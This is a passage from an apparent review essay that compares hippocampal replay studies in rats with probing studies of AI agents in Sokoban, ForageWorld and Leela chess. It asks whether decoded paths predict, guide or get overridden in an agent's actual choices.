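Comparing correct trials with errors gives a more direct test of prediction. Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (*Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch*, 2017) had eight rats run along a six-metre Z-shaped track. The rats stopped for food at each corner, and if they turned the wrong way there, they got no food at the next stop. The researchers called a rat "engaged" during the first and last five seconds of a corner stop and "disengaged" in between. They decoded each burst of place-cell activity to find which arm of the track and which running direction it represented most strongly.

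During engaged periods before correct turns, 81.5 per cent of these events represented one of the two arms that met at the rat's corner. Before wrong turns, the figure was 67.4 per cent, which was no different from chance. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the next turn would be correct, using the arm, the running direction and the ripple strength. Its predictions were right 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.6 per cent when they shuffled the data. Events from disengaged periods did not predict the outcome reliably.

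Of the 1,415 engaged events, only 90 came before a wrong turn, so an observer who always forecast a correct turn would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The shuffled score of about 50 per cent suggests that the analysis gave correct and wrong turns equal weight. That is a fair test of whether replay carries any information, but it means that 62.8 per cent is not the accuracy an observer would achieve during an ordinary session. Because so few events came before wrong turns, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues also could not show that the difference between correct and wrong turns was larger in engaged periods than in disengaged ones.

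More importantly, the classifier predicted whether the rat would turn correctly, but the replay content it used did not specify a turn. An event counted as local if it represented either the arm ahead or the arm the rat had just left. A rat paying attention to the task might replay nearby places more often and make fewer mistakes, even if the replay was not a plan for the turn.

In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, Zheng, Hwaun and colleagues (2021) used a task that let them compare the end of the replay with the exact place where the rat stopped. Four rats ran round a circular track with a row of possible reward sites. On the first lap of each trial, a marker showed the rat where to stop. After 30 seconds in a rest box, the rat ran a second lap without the marker and had to stop at the same site. The site changed only between sessions.

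Replay in the rest box was equally clear before and after both correct and error trials, so a breakdown in replay does not explain the rats' mistakes. As the session went on, replays came to end at the reward site more often than chance on correct trials but not on error trials. This difference also appeared when the researchers looked only at rest periods before the second lap, so it was not just an effect of having eaten.

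However, after a five-minute break, the rats still found the site in a later set of laps, even though replay no longer favoured it. They could evidently find it without the replay bias that had accompanied earlier correct runs. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the memory may have moved to the cortex by then, or that such a simple task no longer needed replay.

### A maze that separates past from future

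In both of these tasks, and in the open arena, the place where the rat should go next is also a place where it has recently eaten. The eight-arm maze experiment that the Simons Foundation described was designed to separate the rat's next goal from recently rewarded places, and replay favoured the recently rewarded places.

Each trial began at a home port. The rat then had to hold its nose in one of two central ports, chosen at random, for 2 to 20 seconds before it could enter one of the eight arms. Only one arm gave a large reward. After the rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the large reward moved to another arm without any signal, and the rat had to search for it. During a search, the arm the rat had just visited, the arm it would visit next and the arm that used to give the large reward were often three different arms. The wait was long enough for the rat to replay any of them.

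Before the choice, about 20 per cent of replays of distant arms represented the previous goal, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected by chance with eight arms. The arm the rat was about to visit appeared only slightly more often than chance, and this did not hold for every rat. The arm it had just left appeared less often than chance. The pattern was much the same once the rat was reliably returning to the new goal and presumably knew where it was going.

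The researchers also looked for a link on individual trials. On average, the rats replayed the arm they were about to visit less than once per trial, so on many trials there was no such replay to decode. A statistical model given how often the rat had replayed its next arm, its last arm, the current goal and the previous goal could barely distinguish upcoming errors from correct choices. Rats were neither more nor less likely to return to the previous goal after replaying it. That last result counts against both the idea that rats replay the path they have adopted and the idea that they replay candidate paths in order to reject them.

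### Why the rat experiments disagree

The researchers who ran the eight-arm experiment offer an explanation for the earlier results. In their maze, replay of the current goal increased gradually as the rat collected rewards there, and became consistently common only after about five rewards. By then, the rat was already choosing that arm reliably. In the open arena, Home gave a reward on every trial, all day. Replay could therefore favour Home because the rat had eaten there many times, and match the next run because the rat was about to go there again.

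Memory of reward explains the preference for Home well, including during the first 19 trials, because the start was new on each of those trials but Home was not. It does not explain why replays before runs to other places matched those runs instead. That result is the main reason to doubt that the arena data reflect only memory of reward.

Part of the disagreement may come from which events each group counted. Pfeiffer and Foster kept only events that traced a long and smooth enough path, which were 25 to 44 per cent of the candidates in each session. The decoder in the eight-arm study worked in 2-millisecond steps and allowed for both smooth movement and jumps, and it classed about 95 per cent of ripples as spatially continuous. If only long, smooth replays guide behaviour, the broader sample would dilute their effect. But the narrower sample would make replay look more like planning than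 it is if smooth replays just happen to point towards well-rewarded places. Applying both sets of criteria to the same recordings would show how much the choice of criteria matters.

The tasks also pose different problems for the rat. In the arena, a rat had to find a direction from a new starting point, and a decoded path could match its run closely or loosely. In the maze, it had to remember which of eight familiar arms to enter, and the way into each arm was always nearly the same. A rat could do that by remembering a place, without representing a route. If rats did this, the maze would be a poor place to look for route planning, but the planning account would also cover fewer situations than its supporters originally intended.

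Timing is another possible explanation. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found both patterns in the same people. Before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After seeing the outcome, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past. An experiment that averaged over both periods could find evidence for either account, depending on how many replay events came from each period.

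That does not easily explain the eight-arm results, because those researchers analysed the period before the choice separately. Most of the waits were also short enough to fall within the 10 to 15 seconds around arrival and departure in which Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found task-related activity. Replay in the human study depended on how useful planning was, which is the more promising part of that result. A rat experiment could vary the usefulness of planning directly, by making some trials solvable from memory and others only by combining familiar paths in a new way.

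### Predicting pushes in Sokoban

Some of these problems are easier to avoid with networks. Every Sokoban level has a new layout, and Bush and colleagues tested their probes on levels the agent had not trained on. A probe that predicts the agent's route on those levels cannot be decoding a memory of an earlier run through the same level.

Base rates are still a problem, because on most boards the agent never visits many of the squares and pushes no box off most of them. If the correct answer were "never" for 90 per cent of squares, a probe that always answered "never" would be 90 per cent accurate but would provide no information about the route. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the average of the separate F1 scores for the five answers. This probe would score about 0.95 for "never" and 0 for each of the four directions, giving it a macro F1 of only 0.19.

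They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. Besides the probe for box pushes, they trained one to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square. At all three layers, both did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Using a three-by-three patch as input instead of a single square helped the raw-board probes considerably but made little difference to the probes that read the network. The network had evidently already brought information from elsewhere on the board to each square.

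The raw-board probe is a weak baseline, however. When its input is one square, it can detect a wall, box or target there, but not whether a box on the other side of the board needs to pass through that square. Even nine squares show little of a route. A deeper network trained on the whole board would predict the agent's behavior much better, but it might do so by computing its own solution.

No decoded path could predict an agent's moves better than a baseline that made full use of the current input. The board, the agent's weights and the contents of its memory together determine the probability of every move it will make, and an observer with enough computing power could find those probabilities by running a copy of the agent. For networks, then, "better than the current input" has to mean better than a similarly simple decoder could do with that input. This problem does not arise in practice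 with rats, because nobody can calculate a rat's next run from what it sees.

Another result from Bush and colleagues does not depend on the choice of baseline. They made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation while the board stayed the same. The probes' predictions improved over those ticks. A probe on the board would have made the same prediction at every tick, so the improvement must have come from what the network did with the board.

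Taufeeque and colleagues measured how far ahead such predictions reach. Their box-direction probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution in the standard training levels takes 30 steps, so 50 steps is a long way ahead in this game, and only the longer episodes could contribute to that result.

That percentage is the share of actual moves that the probe predicted, so arrows for pushes that never happened do not lower it. They do lower the F1 score, which is 86.4. Both figures come from hard levels, and the researchers trained and tested the probe without the first five steps of each episode because the agent's plan was still forming then. The agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, usually near the start of a level, and the probe's F1 score averages only 51 as it starts a circle. The average is 68 at comparable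 moments when the agent does not circle. The high figures therefore describe a route that has had time to settle, and apply less to the agent's first few moves.

Both groups' labels record what the agent went on to do, even on levels it failed. This is one of the strengths of the Sokoban work as a test of prediction. A separate test, steering, is needed to find out whether the agent would push the boxes differently if the arrows changed.

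### Position in a foraging network

A prediction can reach far ahead without containing much of a plan. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks by model-free reinforcement learning to survive in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators, but it sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, so it benefits from remembering where things are.

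The researchers trained a linear decoder to predict, from the network's 512 hidden values, how far and in what direction the agent would have moved after a given number of steps. They fitted it to the first three-quarters of each episode and tested it on the last quarter. It did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the future and equally far into the past. They calculated the chance level from the agent's average displacement per step.

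That baseline does not account for the agent's current position. An agent near the eastern edge of the landscape cannot go much farther east, so its next 50 steps will tend to take it west. These agents also tended to return to their starting point. A decoder given only the agent's current position could use both facts to beat the average displacement without reading a route.

The decoder probably relies largely on information about the agent's current position. The network had been trained to output its position relative to where it started, as well as to seek reward. When the researchers removed the position objective, the decoder no longer beat chance. The agents also did worse in large arenas, so position information was useful to them, but this doesn't show that they were planning. However, the decoders for past and future positions relied on partly different hidden units, and the difference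 grew with distance in time. That separation would be less expected if the decoder used only the current position.

A fairer comparison would give the baseline the agent's position, direction of travel and recent path, and could also include its history with each food patch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that this history helped predict which patch the agent would return to. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently, where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. To pass the test, a decoded destination would have to improve on this baseline's predictions.

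### What the chess figure measures

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe on Leela that identified the landing square of the third move in the best line with 92 per cent accuracy on puzzles held out of its training. They count each player's move separately, so the third move is the same player's next move after the opponent's reply. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights. A random guess among the 64 squares would be right less than 2 per cent of the time, so the random network preserved enough information about the board for the probe to beat chance, but not enough to find most of the moves.

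The figure applies to a carefully selected set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and kept about 22,500, or 2.5 per cent. A puzzle had to meet these conditions:

- A much smaller chess network gave each of the player's moves in the best line a probability of no more than 10 per cent.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent when it reached the position in question.
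- The smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent.

The condition on the smaller network removes puzzles that a rule of thumb would solve, which makes the probe's success more impressive. The condition on the reply makes the line predictable, because nobody could reliably predict the third move if the opponent had several good replies to the first.

The condition on Leela matters most for prediction. The probe's labels came from the best line supplied with each puzzle, not from letting Leela play on. In the selected puzzles, both give the same answer because, once the opponent has made the expected reply, the best move is also the one Leela ranks first. The probe therefore predicts what Leela would play, but only in puzzles where that is the correct move. Its accuracy cannot show whether it decodes the move Leela is going to make or the solution to the puzzle.

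The selection suited the researchers' aim of finding out whether Leela ever looks ahead, and 92 per cent is strong evidence that it does. But the figure does not estimate how often a probe could predict Leela's move after next in chess generally, or even in difficult puzzles. Suppose Leela solved 60 per cent of a harder set of puzzles, and the probe correctly predicted its move after next in 92 per cent of the solved puzzles but only 20 per cent of the others. The probe's overall accuracy would be 63 per cent.

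The set also contains unusually many sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, usually capturing the piece there. The share was 47 per cent in the original collection. Jenner and colleagues found generally weaker effects in the puzzles without this pattern.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves (the player's third and fourth). Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square, since Leela seems to process these patterns differently. In seven-move puzzles where only the first two moves share a landing square, the probe was less accurate for later moves. Its accuracy for the seventh move was low, but still above that of a probe trained on a random network.

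This gradual decline is consistent with look-ahead that becomes less reliable with distance. It is also consistent with a collection of learned patterns, since a pattern that helps predict the next move is usually less useful for predicting the one after that. Cruz acknowledges that his results cannot settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. He also found that the probe could often recover the opponent's moves, so the network's activations contain information about both players' moves in the line.

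### Predicting the particular mistake

When an agent succeeds, the route it takes is often also the best route and the route to a remembered reward. A stricter test therefore uses the agent's mistakes, where these routes differ, and checks whether the decoded path predicts the particular wrong route the agent takes. Because some mistakes are much more common than others, the decoded path has to predict the route better than the frequencies of the mistakes alone would.

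Suppose the reward on the circular track is at site 10 and the rat stops at site 9. The replay in the rest box should have ended at site 9 if it was the rat's plan, or at site 10 if it was a memory of the reward. Zheng and colleagues compared the end of each replay with where the rat then stopped, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The correlation was 0.07 in the first four trials, 0.04 in the next four and 0.02 after the five-minute break. On error trials, the replays did not favour the correct site either.

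The rats gave little sign of guessing on error trials. They ran at the same speed as on correct trials and spent no longer in the rest box beforehand. This weakens one defence of planning, that a rat which has forgotten the site has no plan to replay and simply guesses. A better defence is that most errors were only one site away from the reward, so the decoder had to distinguish neighbouring places. A task in which rats made larger mistakes would give the prediction a better chance to succeed.

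Errors also need their own baselines. In two of the four rats in the eight-arm maze, replay of the arm they were about to visit was more common before errors than before correct choices. These rats may have been planning to enter the wrong arm, but the difference could also arise without a plan. Once a rat had found the goal, the correct next arm was usually the one it had just visited, and rats replayed recently visited arms less, so a wrong arm would tend to appear more often in replay anyway. To test whether replay predicted the mistake, an experimenter would need to compare replay of the same arm, after the same interval since the rat's last visit, on trials when the rat entered it and trials when it did not.

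This version of the test would be easy to run in Sokoban. The labels already include failed levels, so an experimenter could pick out the levels where the agent makes a push that leaves the puzzle unsolvable, then check whether the probe showed an arrow for that push several steps earlier. A high average score isn't enough to show that it did, because correct pushes could account for most of the score.

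Testing this in chess would require new labels because, as Jenner and colleagues point out, if Leela follows a line other than the best one, it is hard to detect without knowing what that line is. An experimenter could obtain that line by taking puzzles that Leela gets wrong and letting the network play both sides from its own mistaken first move. The experimenter could then apply the original probe, without retraining it, to the starting position. If the probe predicted the inferior move that Leela goes on to play, it would be decoding Leela's own line. If it predicted the third move of the correct solution, it would be decoding something that Leela did not act on, perhaps because the network had found the solution and then overridden it.

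## Decoded paths that are not followed

An agent that deliberates represents options it will turn down, so the agents that deliberate most would fail a test that required every decoded path to predict behaviour. But if decoded paths did not have to predict behaviour at all, any mismatch between the two could be explained as an option the agent considered and rejected.

An agent might not follow a path it represents for several reasons. It may have compared the path with another and rejected it. It may represent the path as a warning because it leads to something bad. Or the agent may have worked out a good route, but another process in the same brain or network led it to choose differently. These cases differ in what would happen if the agent did not represent the path. Without a rejected candidate, the agent would usually do the same thing. Without a warning, it would be more likely to reach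 the bad outcome, and without an overridden solution, it would be even less likely to make the right move.

### Replay into a shock zone

The best-known example of a possible warning comes from an experiment by Wu and colleagues, described in Pfeiffer's review. Rats explored a straight track and then received a pair of mild shocks at one end. Afterwards they stopped and turned round before reaching that end. In the pauses just before they turned, replay traced a path into the shock zone. The rats didn't take that path, so none of these replays correctly predicted the next run. Pfeiffer takes them as evidence that replay informs behaviour without dictating it, possibly by reactivating information about how bad the place was, stored in the amygdala, a region involved in fear.

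Replay could also have entered the shock zone simply because the rats had spent time there. They had run the whole track in three phases before the shocks began, and at first they strongly preferred the dark half, which later contained the shock zone. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, experience of a place makes later replay of it more likely, and simulated replay enters the shock zone for this reason. The simulated replays still help the animal learn to avoid the zone, so they would be training for later choices, whether or not they affect the present one.

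The shape of the track also matters, because a replay that starts from the rat's position in the middle of a straight track can go only two ways, and one of them leads to the shock. To show that the replay acts as a warning, an experimenter would check whether the rat turns back more often after pauses with a replay into the shock zone than after pauses at the same spot without one.

In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023) had four rats run to a point where three arms led back to a large food reward. After a baseline period, the researchers added shocks to two of the arms. The safe arm was the one each rat had liked least. The rats learned to take it, and together they made only one wrong choice in the final test period.

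The researchers found 98 replay events after the shocks began. Most occurred at the main food site, where the rat had to wait ten seconds between trials, and only two rats had any at the point where the arms divided. One of these rats twice replayed a path up a shock arm and then took the safe one, much like the rats on the straight track. The other had six replays there, including two pairs in which a replay of a shock arm came just before a replay of the safe arm. On those trials the researchers had closed all the arms except one, so the rat had no choice to make, even though the paired replays look like deliberation.

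Across all events, replay did not favour the safe arm, or the arm the rat would enter next, or the one it had just left. Ormond and colleagues conclude that replay probably did not support route planning in this task. They also argue that if the rats had needed replay to choose an arm, more of it would have occurred where the arms divided, since the rats were free to stop there.

However, the researchers do not rule out planning, partly because they could not work out what it would predict. Earlier studies had linked replay both to routes that animals take and to routes they avoid, so replay of any arm would have been compatible with planning. A rat that considered all three arms before every choice would replay each a third of the time, just as it would if replay were random.

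The number of events was also small. Suppose 60 of them could be compared with the rat's next free choice. About 20 would match by chance, and the researchers would need about 28 matches to rule out chance at the usual significance threshold. If replay matched the next choice 40 per cent of the time, an experiment of this size would miss the effect about four times in five.

### Two futures in alternating theta cycles

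Candidate paths should be easiest to see when an agent switches quickly between them. *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2020) reports this switching in running rats. It appeared in theta sequences, the short sweeps ahead of a moving animal, rather than in replay. The rats ran up the centre of a forked maze at about 50 centimetres a second and had to alternate between the left and right arms to earn food.

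As a rat approached the fork, cells with place fields in the left and right arms could fire on alternate theta cycles, so the hippocampus switched between representing one arm and the other about every 125 milliseconds. The researchers looked for stretches in which the decoded arm alternated for at least four cycles in a row. If each cycle represented an arm at random, one in eight sets of four cycles would alternate perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the order of the cycles, they got as much alternation as in the real data only about three times in a thousand. Of the 141 stretches they found, 93 were individually unlikely to have occurred by chance.

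The arm the rat did not choose, like the one it chose, was decoded mainly in the second half of the theta cycle, when place cells normally represent locations ahead of the animal. The decoder was therefore not just picking up noise about the rat's present position. Individual cells were also more likely to skip every other cycle when the rat approached the fork than when it ran back, which links the pattern to the coming choice.

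Even so, the decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would enter. A rat comparing two arms should represent them evenly, so this does not refute deliberation. But Kay and colleagues also lack evidence for deliberation, such as a tendency to choose the arm represented more often or last. The rats were still learning the task, and the researchers limit their conclusion to those conditions.

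The same study gives a reason to doubt that the switching is deliberation. Hippocampal activity also alternated between the rat's direction of travel and the opposite direction, sometimes within a single theta cycle and while the rat was running. A rat running at full speed is unlikely to be considering turning back several times a second. The evidence for individual stretches is weaker here, since only about 6 per cent passed the shuffle test, compared with 66 per cent of the left-right stretches, but the overall pattern was very unlikely to be chance. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a later review by some of the same researchers, suggests that such firing may represent possibilities in general, not only projections of the animal's own past or future.

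If so, the hippocampus may supply alternatives whether or not the rat has a decision to make, and another region may use them when the rat does. The prefrontal cortex, which contributes to decisions, is a plausible candidate. *Skipping ahead*, a review of the circuit by Robinson and Brandon (2021), points out that the prefrontal cortex also represents future paths on alternating theta cycles.

### Leela's forgotten puzzles

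In chess, a researcher can know that the path an agent failed to follow was the right one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of puzzles in which Leela seems to work out the winning move but plays a different one. The figures below come from the paper's November 2026 revision.

The researchers used the logit lens, which shows what move a network would choose if it stopped partway through its computation. Each of Leela's 15 layers adds its output to a list of numbers for each square. To read the choice after the tenth layer, the researchers replaced the outputs of the last five layers with zeros. They kept the rescaling that Leela applies after each addition, and passed the result to the part of the network that normally turns the final numbers into move probabilities. This requires no training. Other versions train a decoder to reproduce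 the network's final answer, which would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

To check that these early choices were meaningful, the researchers played the layers against one another at chess. The ratings rose from 993 after the sixth layer to 1,082 after the eleventh, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 for the whole network. The choices also change in ways a chess player would recognise. In one puzzle, Black can sacrifice a knight on g3 and then deliver checkmate with a rook. The early layers rank captures highest. The knight move leads after the seventh layer with 27 per cent, then falls behind a check that loses the queen. It trails a rook move after the thirteenth layer but has 88 per cent in the final output.

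In a forgotten puzzle, the correct first move is the top choice after some earlier layer but not after the final one. The researchers used filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, keeping only puzzles in which Leela found the player's later moves once the line had started. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved, so forgetting is not rare. The researchers also found it in the other Leela networks they checked.

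A move can rank first at an early layer without any look-ahead. Each puzzle gives 15 chances for this, at the input and each of the first 14 layers, and most of the correct moves were checks or captures, which a simple rule of thumb would favour. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

On the forgotten puzzles, a probe identified the third move of the solution with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. Part of this gap may reflect the positions rather than a weaker representation, because probes trained on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles. Leela had chosen a different first move, so the researchers had to give the probe the landing square of the correct one. The 79 per cent therefore measures how well the third move can be decoded when that square is already known.

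Activation patching does not depend on a probe. When the researchers replaced the activations at the square where the third move lands, the correct first move usually became less likely. They counted a puzzle as showing look-ahead if this effect was larger than 95 per cent of the effects from patching random squares. Of the puzzles they could test, 86 per cent met that standard.

One head in a late layer has an attention weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Removing that single weight cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent in one mate-in-two puzzle. In 62 per cent of forgotten puzzles, removing it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

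The effect on Leela's top choice was smaller. The researchers tested the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still led after the fourteenth layer. Removing the weight displaced that move in 30 per cent of them, while removing all the others displaced it in 10 per cent. Removing both the weight and a similar one in a second head displaced it in 44 per cent. Information may reach the first square by other routes, so the 30 and 44 per cent figures are lower bounds on how often the early solution depended on look-ahead. They do not show that it did so in every forgotten puzzle.

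### Why the solution loses

The correct move often loses its lead very late. In 63 per cent of forgotten puzzles, it is still ahead after the last attention step, the final point at which the squares exchange information. Only the final layer's feed-forward step remains, and it processes each square separately. Leela then replaces the solution with a quiet move (neither a check nor a capture) in 68 per cent of cases. The solutions are rarely quiet, and 87 per cent of them involve a sacrifice.

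Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used scores for features such as king safety that programmers had written by hand for an older chess engine, Stockfish 8. For each layer, they calculated how much a feature would change on average if the layer's probabilities decided the move:

preference = sum over legal moves of P(move) × change in the feature

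Suppose a sacrifice lowers the safety of the player's king by 20 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 60 per cent and the quiet move 40, its preference for king safety is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 10 = −8. If a later layer gives them 20 and 80 per cent, its preference is +4. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the opposing king. The late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

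The researchers then steered Leela away from safety. Using positions from general play, they found the direction of change in the activations that would make Leela respond more to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations after the fourteenth layer the opposite way. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same push but failed 129 that it had solved before. Random pushes helped much less.

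This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the forgetting, but 71.7 per cent is not the share of puzzles in which it was the cause. In the larger set, the same push solved 62 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier choice to recover. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so making Leela bolder in general will produce some correct answers. We would expect the much higher rate for forgotten puzzles if many of their solutions were already present, although the puzzles that no layer solved may also be harder.

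Leela's training would not have rewarded the quiet moves. Leela learns to imitate a tree search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent 93 per cent of its visits on the correct move. Leela probably never encountered these positions in training and followed a pattern that works well in others. The final layer adds about 600 rating points to Leela's play, so removing it to solve these puzzles would make Leela weaker overall.

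It is less clear that Leela evaluated the solution as winning. The same 15 layers feed a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. Its average estimate for a win is 22 per cent on forgotten puzzles and 63 per cent on solved ones. When the researchers play the correct move before taking the estimate, the figure for forgotten puzzles rises to 76 per cent. Leela can evaluate the line correctly once it has begun, but its estimate beforehand does not reflect having found a win.

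Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimate by noting that the value head learns to predict how the game will go if Leela plays as it usually does. If Leela is unlikely to play the winning move, its chances of winning are lower. When they averaged the value head's estimates after each legal move, weighted by Leela's probability of playing it, they got 23 per cent, almost the same as the direct estimate. This is consistent with Leela finding the solution and overriding it, but also with Leela representing the line without working out that it wins, then dropping it because the first move looked dangerous.

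On either reading, researchers can decode the solution, and it affects the move probabilities, but Leela does not play it. A researcher who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move.

### Separate tests for candidates and adopted plans

The prediction test needs to treat a path the agent is considering differently from one it has settled on. The version below is a synthesis, not taken from any single study, but it follows Pfeiffer's idea that replay can inform a choice without determining it.

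A candidate path should change the probability of the choice it leads to, in the direction that the agent's evaluation of the path predicts. For the same agent in the same situation, the change is

shift = log odds of the choice with the path represented − log odds without it

The shift should be positive if the path compares well with the alternatives and negative if it compares badly. A path that looks good but not best might have little effect, so the test works best when the outcomes differ widely. The experimenter also has to judge the path by something other than the agent's choice, such as the size of a reward or the presence of a shock. Otherwise the experimenter could call a path attractive whenever the agent took it and a warning whenever it did not.

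Suppose a rat faces an arm that contains food on some days and gives a shock on others, and the experimenter records 100 pauses of each kind:

| | Enters the arm without replaying it | Enters the arm after replaying it | Shift in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food days | 50 of 100 | 65 of 100 | +0.62 |
| Shock days | 20 of 100 | 8 of 100 | −1.06 |
| Both together | 70 of 200 | 73 of 200 | +0.07 |

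Replay affects the rat's choice on both kinds of day, but the effects almost cancel when the days are combined. An experimenter who tested only whether rats tend to enter the arms they replay would therefore find nothing. Analyzing the days separately reveals the effects, but fear could still cause both the replay and the retreat. The stronger version of the test therefore changes the replayed path directly.

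The evidence from rats does not yet meet this standard. Replay into the shock zone came before the rats turned back, which is the right order, but meeting the standard requires a comparison with similar pauses that lacked such a replay. In Gillespie's eight-arm maze, replaying the previous goal did not shift the choice in either direction. The alternating theta sequences resemble a comparison between candidates, but they have not been shown to affect the choice.

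Leela's forgotten solutions are better examples of candidate paths. The value head provides an independent evaluation, and in 97 per cent of the puzzles it rates the position after the correct move above the position after Leela's own choice. Removing the attention weight that carries the look-ahead tends to make the correct move less likely, so the line was increasing the chance that Leela would play it. The solution therefore passes as a candidate path in many of these puzzles, even though Leela plays a different move.

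The requirement is stricter for an adopted plan, which must match what the agent does unless something such as a closed door prevents the agent from following it. The experimenter must decide beforehand what counts as adoption. In a rat, the adopted plan might be the last sequence before the rat enters an arm, and in the DRC it might be the arrows that remain stable for several moves.

Leela commits to a first move when its forward pass ends, and in a forgotten puzzle that move is not the solution, so the solution is not its adopted plan. An experimenter could test whether Leela had another plan by trying to decode a continuation of the quiet move it played. If none can be decoded, Leela may have chosen that move without looking ahead along it.

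## Does the path change when the goal or the route changes?

If an agent plans its route, the route should depend on where the goal is and which ways are open. To test this, an experimenter changes only the goal or only the passable route. The decoded path should then change to match, before the agent has practised the new solution. It should end at the new location if the goal has moved, or go around the barrier to the same goal if one has been added.

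The timing matters because a path decoded after practice may be a memory of it. If the food in a maze moves from the left arm to the right, a path into the right arm decoded before the rat has run there for the food cannot be a memory of doing so. The rat still has to learn about the change, for example by seeing a new barrier or hearing a signal, so "before practice" means after the agent has this information but before it has run the new route. The agent may still build the route from familiar pieces, because planning often works that way.

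### Why a moved goal differs from a moved barrier

An agent can sometimes adjust to a moved goal without working out a route. One way is to store a successor representation, a table of how often the agent expects to visit each place after taking a given step, with later visits counting for less. (The "need" term in Mattar and Daw's theory is a quantity of this kind.) If M holds these expected visits and R the reward at each place, then

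value of a step = sum over places of M(step, place) × R(place)

Suppose a rat at a fork has a table that lists 0.9 expected visits to the left box and none to the right box if it goes left, and the reverse if it goes right. Food worth 1 then moves from the left box to the right box. This changes only R, so once the rat knows about the move, going left is worth 0, going right is worth 0.9, and the rat can switch at once.

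Now suppose the food stays in the right box but a barrier closes the passage to it. The rat could still reach it through the left box and a back door it has never used. The old table still values going right at 0.9 and going left at 0, because it records where the rat's past habits led. The rat will choose wrongly until it corrects M. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* points out that a successor representation has to be relearned when the layout changes. A related table, which assumes that the animal moves at random, is much easier to correct.

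A path that bends round a new barrier therefore requires updated knowledge of the layout, while a path to a moved goal may not. But a path can follow the updated layout without being planned. In that model, replay moves between places linked by a short open route, so it goes round walls without calculating whether the path is worth taking.

*A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* (Gao, 2023) shows how exploration alone could produce this effect. As a simulated rat wanders through a maze, the connection between two place cells settles at a strength that reflects how often they fire together. Cells on opposite sides of a wall rarely fire together, so their connection stays weak. Activity that later drifts through the network follows the strong connections and goes around the wall. After the layout changes, more exploration retrains the connections, and the activity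 takes the new routes.

The simulated rat does plan with these sequences. It generates several and tends to set off in the direction of the one that most strongly activates cells storing closeness to the reward. But in this model the paths already respect the walls before the rat compares them, so a real rat could generate paths that respect the walls without being able to compare them.

### Replay around transparent barriers

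The most thorough barrier experiment is in Widloski and Foster's *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers* (2022). Rats searched for liquid chocolate in a square arena, 90 centimetres on a side, with nine wells. As in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, the chocolate alternated between a Home well and unpredictable ones. Before each session, the researchers moved the Home well and rearranged six barriers among 12 slots, which allow 924 layouts. The barriers were rows of thin transparent rods that the rats could see and smell through. Some rats had more than 90 sessions, so they had encountered many conflicting layouts in the same arena.

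The researchers scored each small step of a replay by its direction relative to nearby barriers. In simplified form,

score = w × (|sin θ| − |cos θ|)

where θ is the angle between the step and a line running straight at the barrier, and w is larger close to barriers. A step parallel to a barrier scores +w, a step straight through it scores −w, and a step at 45 degrees scores 0. They averaged the scores for each session, then calculated what the same replays would have scored in each of the other 923 layouts. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, the true layout scored higher than 95 per cent of the alternatives. Chance would produce one or two such sessions.

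If few cells have place fields near a barrier, the decoder has little data there, and replay could appear to avoid the barrier even if it doesn't. To guard against this, Widloski and Foster left out replay steps that began within four centimetres of any slot. They also measured how long activity representing one location took to follow activity representing another, ignoring any activity in between. The delay was longer when a barrier separated the two locations. This second analysis used about ten times as many spikes as the replays alone.

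The place cells changed much less than the replays. Between neighbouring sessions, 58 per cent of single-cell comparisons showed a stable firing map, as did 87 per cent of comparisons of the whole population's activity at a location. When the researchers decoded replays with maps from a neighbouring session, the decoded paths stayed largely the same. This shows that the new paths came from a new order of firing, not from a decoder that had learned the new layout. The equivalent test in an AI agent is to keep the probe frozen while the task changes.

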